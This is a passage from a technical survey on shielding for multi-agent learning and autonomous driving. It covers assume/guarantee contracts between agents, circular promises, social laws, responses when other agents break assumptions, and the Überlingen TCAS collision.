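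Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow (2016) had already computed promises automatically for a related problem in *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor*. Their method ranks components by importance and calculates the least that the more important ones need from the others. In their example, a car wants to reach an exit, but another car is beside it in the right-hand lane. Speeding up or slowing down might fail because the other car could do the same. If the other car promises to slow down, the first can speed up and change lane ahead of it. If the other car promises to speed up, the first can slow down and change lane behind it. The method helps a car complete a manoeuvre rather than producing a shield, but it shows that a designer need not guess every promise.

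Such an order does not always exist. If the line of cars drove around a ring road, every car would have another behind it, so no car could make its promise first.

### Why circular promises can fail

Brorholt and colleagues rule out the obvious solution for the ring road, which is to let every car rely on the promise of the car behind, because such circular reasoning is generally unsound.

Suppose each car on the bridge promises that there will be no collision, and each shield assumes that the other car keeps this promise. The designer of each shield therefore deletes the collision at (1,1) from the model, and driving on is safe in the model that remains. Both safety proofs are valid under their assumptions, but both shields permit 1, and the cars collide.

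Adalat and colleagues make circular promises sound by checking the whole contract at once:

1. They translate each promise into a monitor, a small program that follows events and enters a bad state once the promise is irreparably broken.
2. They check that the promises together imply the safety rule for the whole team.
3. They combine the state of the environment with the states of all the monitors. S₀ contains every combined state in which no promise is broken.
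4. They repeat the following step until nothing changes:

Sₖ₊₁ = the states x in Sₖ for which every agent has a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions is certain to lead into Sₖ

5. If the starting state is still in the final set, the contract is certified, and each agent's shield receives that agent's lists.

Promises do not remove anything from the model. At the bridge, (1,1) still causes a collision, so the check rejects the list {0,1} for both agents. It accepts {0,1} for one agent and {0} for the other, and a fixed rule decides which agent gets which list.

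The usual induction then shows that the system never leaves the final set. Every promise holds in that set, and together the promises imply safety. At each step, the proof uses only the present state and the fact that every agent picks from its own list, so proving one agent's promise doesn't require first assuming another's.

The check covers the joint state of all the agents and their monitors, so it lacks the main efficiency advantage of ordered promises. However, it can handle agents that depend on one another, and it lets the designer compare many contracts. A search program generates candidate contracts from simple building blocks and keeps those that pass. During training, a second program switches between these certified contracts, increasingly picking those that earn the team more reward. Switching is safe because every certified contract has passed the check.

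### Tests in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 learning algorithms and variants in six simulated environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The table shows how many contracts the search tried and how long training took for one of these algorithms, IPPO, in which each agent learns separately.

| Environment | What must not happen | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | Training without a shield | Training with contracts |
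|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure plates | A runner has no way back through a door | 2 | 1 | 0.81 h | 0.85 h |
| Warehouse | An empty robot stays in the way of one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0.90 h | 0.96 h |
| Route building | An agent blocks a route reserved for another | 4,097 | 81 | 0.81 h | 0.88 h |
| Trains | Trains block each other permanently | 4,097 | 337 | 1.04 h | 1.04 h |
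| Food gathering | An attempt to collect food fails | 4,097 | 390 | 0.73 h | 0.80 h |
| Line of cars | A gap becomes too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | 0.72 h | 0.73 h |

In the first three environments, no set of ordinary local shields can enforce the rule. In the pressure plate environment, for example, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner passes through. If either agent may step off at any time, the runner's shield cannot let the runner enter a doorway. Once both agents promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner may go through.

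In the other three environments, ordinary local shields exist, and agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields. Their reward approached that of a team with central control and a central shield. The certified contracts guarantee safety by construction, so these tests mainly measured how much reward the agents could still earn.

Contracts lengthened training by at most 10%, but this excludes the time spent searching for and certifying them. The teams were also small, with two or three controlled agents. In each environment the search kept at most two contracts that required more than the safety rule, so the program that selects contracts seems to have had few real alternatives. The results are good evidence that promises can recover useful behaviour, but they provide little evidence about larger teams.

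### What the guarantee needs

Melcer and colleagues (2024) design their protocol on the assumption that all agents follow it. The agents must also follow the same version. In the bridge example, either solution is safe if both cars use it, but if each car uses the one that favours itself, both may drive onto the bridge. Adalat and colleagues therefore let the team change contracts only between episodes, when all the agents can agree on the new one.

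The model must include everything that can happen. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. The proof would have succeeded for the faulty versions too, because it does not cover events missing from the model.

Each agent must also observe enough to know which list applies. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the split fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 must adapt to a difference it cannot see. The split works if it instead fixes agent 2's action and lets agent 1 adapt. Melcer and colleagues (2024) use a logic solver to search for workable splits. The search can fail even when suitable shields exist, because no algorithm can settle every case.

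They tested this on a grid where agents see only adjacent squares unless one of them switches on a flashlight. When the light took three steps to recharge, split shields with a memory of one step earned 74.9, compared with 84.7 for a central shield. When it took six steps, the split shields earned 30.0 and the central shield earned 76.9.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give their local shields a longer memory. Even two agents that see nothing can then reach their targets, because each shield prescribes its agent's moves step by step. When agents observed little, Yang and Yoshida's more permissive shield sometimes could not find any action that was certain to be safe. With three agents moving at random on a crowded 4 by 4 grid, this happened in 41.4% of runs when they could see one square ahead, and in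 2.2% when they could see two. There were no collisions in either case.

### Newcomers and faulty shields

A shield that relies on another agent's promise can become unsafe when an unshielded agent replaces that agent. Suppose car 1's shield lets it onto the bridge because car 2 has promised to wait, but an unshielded car takes car 2's place. That car may drive onto the bridge too and collide with car 1, even though car 1's shield worked as designed. A shield that accounted for every action the other car could take would have kept car 1 off the bridge.

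How much of the proof is lost depends on who relied on the broken promise. In the ordered line of cars, a faulty shield in the rearmost car undermines the proof for every controlled car ahead of it. A fault in the controlled car nearest the front affects only that car's proof, because no other car relies on its promise. In a contract certified all at once, a single forbidden action invalidates the proof for the whole team, though distant agents may still be in no danger. If the action takes the system out of the certified set, the other shields have no lists to choose from, because Adalat and colleagues define the lists only inside that set.

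A joint certificate covers a fixed set of agents, so adding a new agent can cause difficulties even if it has a shield. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) defines contracts for tasks instead of particular agents, so any agent that can fulfil a contract can take it over without changes to the others. These contracts guarantee that an agent will complete a task within a time limit with a certain probability, so they are not safety shields. The method also assumes that agents with no current task can stay idle without disturbing the rest.

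### Social laws for robots

The idea of programming agents to follow rules that other agents can rely on is older than shielding. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined a building with a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could not manage them all, and constant negotiation would be slow. They proposed that everyone adopt a set of laws in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path. Every programmer obeys the laws and may assume the others do too.

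They show how much the choice of law matters for robots on a square grid. Under their simplest traffic law, all the robots move constantly along one winding route that passes through every square. The robots never collide and need no sensors, but on a 10 by 10 grid a robot may need 99 moves to reach the square next to it. A better law creates one-way lanes and makes robots give way at junctions to whichever arrived first. Robots can then take nearly the shortest route, but they must detect others one square away. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

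A social law suits a changing population better than a contract with one promise per named agent. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted an open system in which people can add or remove robots without reprogramming the rest. If the law was designed for the new number of robots, a newcomer only has to obey it.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, looked for laws that restrict agents as little as possible while still letting them reach their goals. The search for the most permissive shield is similar. But Adalat and colleagues found that agents can earn more reward under a stricter contract if it makes coordination easier to learn.

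The theory of social laws assumed that agents would obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this is doubtful when agents have different designers, because it may be irrational for a designer to follow some laws. At the bridge, the maker of car 2 gains nothing from a contract that always gives car 1 the right of way. Car 2's shield can stop its controller from breaking the promise, but the maker can still weaken the shield or leave it out.

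## When another agent breaks the assumption

If a driver runs a red light, or a faulty shield lets a robot take an action it was assumed to avoid, the conditional guarantee no longer applies. Switching to a more cautious shield, with a larger assumed action set W, works only from some states.

### Where switching restores the guarantee

Let W₂ be the narrow set that the shield has been using and W₁ a larger one that includes the violation. Their safe sets are S₂ and S₁, and by the earlier proof S₁ lies inside S₂. Picture two closed curves, one inside the other. The inner curve encloses S₁ and the outer one encloses S₂. What remains of the guarantee after a violation depends on where the state has landed:

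- Inside the inner curve, the cautious shield can take over and keep the system safe against everything in W₁.
- Between the curves, the cautious shield has no action that is certain to be safe. The old guarantee still applies if the other agent goes back to W₂ and stays there.
- Outside the outer curve, neither guarantee applies, even if the other agent behaves perfectly from then on.

The earlier road game shows all three cases. The follower drives at speed 3. Its shield assumes the leader always advances at least one cell, and lets the follower hold its speed at any gap of 3 or more. In the same step, the leader stands still.

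| Gap before | Gap after | Where the state lands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Inside both safe sets | The follower can stop in time |
| 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | Between the curves | The follower is safe only if the leader moves again |
| 3 | 0 | Outside both safe sets | The follower hits the leader even if it advances one cell per step |

With a gap of 5, the follower was inside the worst-case safe set until the leader stopped. It left that set because its shield had allowed an action that the worst-case shield would have blocked. So a designer can't rely on switching just because the follower is in the worst-case safe set when the violation begins.

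Switching can fail from every extra state that a narrow assumption makes available. For switching always to work from a state, every violation would have to leave the system in S₁. The shielded agent could then avoid harm against all of W₁ by using the narrow shield until the first violation and the cautious one afterwards. The state would therefore already belong to S₁, so it would not be an extra state.

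The shielded agent must still act in those states. Damm and colleagues suggest looking for a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other agents do. If the leader is the only other car nearby, braking as hard as possible is dominant for the follower. With another car close behind, there may be no dominant strategy, because braking is better if the leader stops and worse if the car behind speeds up.

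### Why detection can come too late

To detect a violation, the shield compares two successive observations, works out which action the other agent took, and checks whether that action was in W. By then the action has had its effect. Noisy sensors add further delay, because reacting to every odd measurement would raise many false alarms.

An agent can violate an assumption by failing to act. Suppose a driver approaches a red light at 14 m/s, and the shield assumes only that the driver will stop at the line and can brake at up to 8 m/s². The driver can still comply until 12 m before the line, so the shield cannot detect a violation until 0.9 seconds before the car crosses it. If the shield instead assumes that drivers start braking early enough to stop at 3 m/s², it detects the violation 33 m before the line, or 2.3 seconds ahead. The stricter assumption gives an earlier warning, but it also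 flags every driver who brakes late and still stops.

Nakamura and Bansal attribute the late warning in their stop-sign example to their neural predictor, which took account of the waiting cars around the offending driver and wrongly predicted that this driver would wait too. The shielded car was travelling at 21 m/s and could brake at 10 m/s², so it needed 22 m to stop. It had only 6 m left, so no change of shield at that point could have kept it out of the junction.

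The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) recommends that cars predict lawful behaviour while watching for signs of rule-breaking. It adds that a well-informed predictor would give a U-turn essentially zero probability where a sign forbids it. If a shield that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule sets this probability to exactly zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the car observes, so the shield needs a separate check for rule-breaking.

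### Dropping a broken rule from the forecast

A car can drop one assumption about one road user instead of switching its whole shield. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) describe a method that calculates everywhere another road user could go without breaking a list of assumptions. The assumptions include physical limits, such as maximum acceleration, and traffic rules, such as not reversing and not driving against the traffic. The method calculates a separate region for each group of assumptions and keeps only the area where all the regions overlap. The shielded car's planned path must stay out of that area.

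In every planning cycle, the method checks each road user's latest measured state against the assumptions. If a road user exceeds a numerical limit, the method raises that user's limit to the measured value plus a small allowance. For example, it initially assumes that drivers stay within 1.2 times the speed limit. If a driver reaches 1.5 times the speed limit, that driver's assumed maximum becomes 1.6 times. If a road user breaks a yes-or-no rule, such as the ban on reversing, the method drops the rule for that user. Either change enlarges the predicted area and leaves the shielded car less room, but the assumptions about everyone else stay in force. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a software tool based on this approach, works the same way.

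Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction on a BMW during four 17 km drives near Munich in March 2019. A human drove, and the researchers calculated the automated car's paths afterwards. The table shows how often the method had to change an assumption about a detected moving road user.

| Assumption | Initial limit | Predictions in which it changed | Average new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle: acceleration or braking | 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.5 m/s² |
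| Motor vehicle: speed | 1.2 × speed limit | 0.21% | 1.43 × speed limit |
| Motor vehicle: stays on permitted roads and lanes | – | 2.27% | Dropped |
| Pedestrian: acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.18 m/s² |
| Pedestrian: speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% | 3.39 m/s |
| Cyclist: stays on permitted roads and lanes | – | 31.07% | Dropped |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these changes to measurement errors and gaps in the car's map, which sometimes had no lane for a cyclist, rather than to misbehaviour. A violation detector therefore also catches the shielded car's own mistakes, and the response is sensible whether the car or the other agent is at fault. Koschi and Althoff consider their initial limits reasonable because the average new values were only slightly higher. That seems right for motor vehicles but not for pedestrians, whose average new acceleration limit was more than twice the initial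 one.

The car found a safe path in all but a few situations. In one of the exceptions, the software did not take into account that an oncoming car had to give way, and it had also dropped the road rule for a nearby cyclist.

A car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when another agent breaks the assumption. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that checks each intended path against everything other road users may legally do, and provides a fallback for critical situations. In a car park test by Koschi and Althoff, every approved path ended in a stop within 1.6 seconds. When a pedestrian blocked the way and no new path passed the check, the car completed the last approved path and stopped.

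However, the car checked that last path before the violation, using the old assumptions. The enlarged area may now overlap the path, as it does between the two curves. If a collision has become inevitable, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that reduces its severity. The car still guarantees legal safety, meaning that it does not cause the accident.

A violation can also leave a planner with no solution. If another driver cuts in illegally, the shielded car is immediately too close, and a planner that treats the safe distance as an absolute requirement rejects every path. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) instead heavily penalizes violations of the safe distance. The planner can then always choose a path that restores the distance, although the penalty alone does not prove that the path is safe.

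### Tolerating a limited number of violations

The same problem arises in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications. The specification usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that a controller satisfies this statement whatever it does after an assumption has failed. In the paper's example, an air traffic system is built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them and still satisfy the specification.

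One remedy is to build a controller that tolerates a limited number of violations. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu for constructing k-resilient controllers, which keep their guarantees as long as no more than k violations occur between periods of normal behaviour that are long enough for recovery. Tolerating violations of one assumption can make it impossible to tolerate violations of another, so the method lists the best combinations for the designer to choose from.

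In the road game, the calculation only has to count the violations still to come. The table shows the gap the follower needs if the leader normally advances at least one cell but may stand still in a limited number of steps.

| Speed | Leader never stands still | At most 1 step | At most 2 steps | Any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

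At speed 4, the follower needs one more cell of gap for each violation it must tolerate, up to the full worst-case gap. After one violation, it can brake and regain its reserve within three normal steps. A follower that keeps the gap in the third column is therefore safe however often the leader stands still, provided at least three normal steps separate the violations. This gap suits occasional lapses and sensor glitches, but it does not help against a leader that stays stopped, because every step then counts as a new violation.

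*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) is about finding strategies that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) describes a method that gives robots built-in recovery moves and updates the assumptions whenever an observation contradicts them.

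Updating a specification after an assumption fails can remove more than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, illustrate this with a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. It must eventually serve every request, serve only one device at a time, and serve neither while the connection is locked. The designer assumed that the connection would never be locked, but then it is. An earlier repair method deleted this assumption and, to make the task possible again, also deleted the rule against serving devices during a lock. Their method instead weakens the assumption, for example to "the connection always becomes available again eventually", so the controller can keep all its guarantees.

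Their program searches for such repairs automatically. In five case studies it preserved every original guarantee, whereas deleting formulas lost at least one guarantee in three of them. But it examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications in the largest case, and Georgescu and colleagues consider it too slow to use during operation. Engineers can use it beforehand to prepare repairs for violations they expect. Even an instant repair would only give a shield a new W, and the current state might already lie outside the corresponding safe set.

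### Planning ahead for unlikely behaviour

Unlikely behaviour can cause problems even when it stays within the shield's assumption. A planner that relies on a forecast may drive up to the edge of the safe set, where one unexpected move by another driver forces an emergency manoeuvre. *SHARP* avoids this by including the shield in the plan. When the planner simulates a future in which the shield would override its action, it also simulates the override and counts it against the plan.

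The planner considers a tree of possible futures with at most 70 nodes. It picks branches that lead to clearly different outcomes instead of just the most probable ones, because a rare move by the other driver may be the one that triggers the shield. It also accounts for what the car will have learned about the driver by then. Each planning problem took about 60 milliseconds to solve on a laptop.

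The researchers tested *SHARP* in simulations of motorway overtaking and a junction, each with 50 recorded human trajectories. They compared it with a planner that had the same shield and forecasts but did not anticipate overrides. *SHARP* reduced the average driving cost by at least 16%, and in the overtaking test it also triggered the shield less often. In one run, it waited behind a driver who was about to change lanes and overtook once the way was clear, while the other planner triggered the shield repeatedly.

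These are gains in efficiency and comfort, because the same worst-case shield protected both planners. The idea seems at least as useful for a shield with a narrow W, which could use it to avoid lingering between the two curves when a small delay would keep it inside the inner one. The trusted inference regions described earlier are a related precaution. *SHARP* itself assumes that people do not react to the car, although it still did better than the other planner against a simulated driver who did react.

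### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which warns the crew about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. These paired instructions are a contract in the sense of the previous section, since each is safe if the other crew follows theirs.

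Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The Swiss air traffic controller was working at two screens while a colleague rested, and noticed the conflict late. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction but kept descending, and the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated the order to descend. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet.

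The TCAS plan would work only if both crews followed its coordinated instructions, and the controller's plan assumed that the Boeing would stay level. If both crews had relied on the same source, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. The report lists the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. It also cites incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the more important safeguard, so its crew had some reason to obey the controller.

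Controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through because the main telephone system there was down for maintenance. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS could reverse its instructions in some encounters, but the version then in use did not do so here because the aircraft were descending together at almost the same height.

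The investigators recommended in October 2002 that pilots be required to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization made this explicit in its procedures in November 2003, so that each crew could expect the other to do the same. Engineers also changed the software. TCAS version 7.1 detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending towards a collision, and can reverse its instruction to the crew that is complying. The European Union required existing airliners to have it by December 2015.
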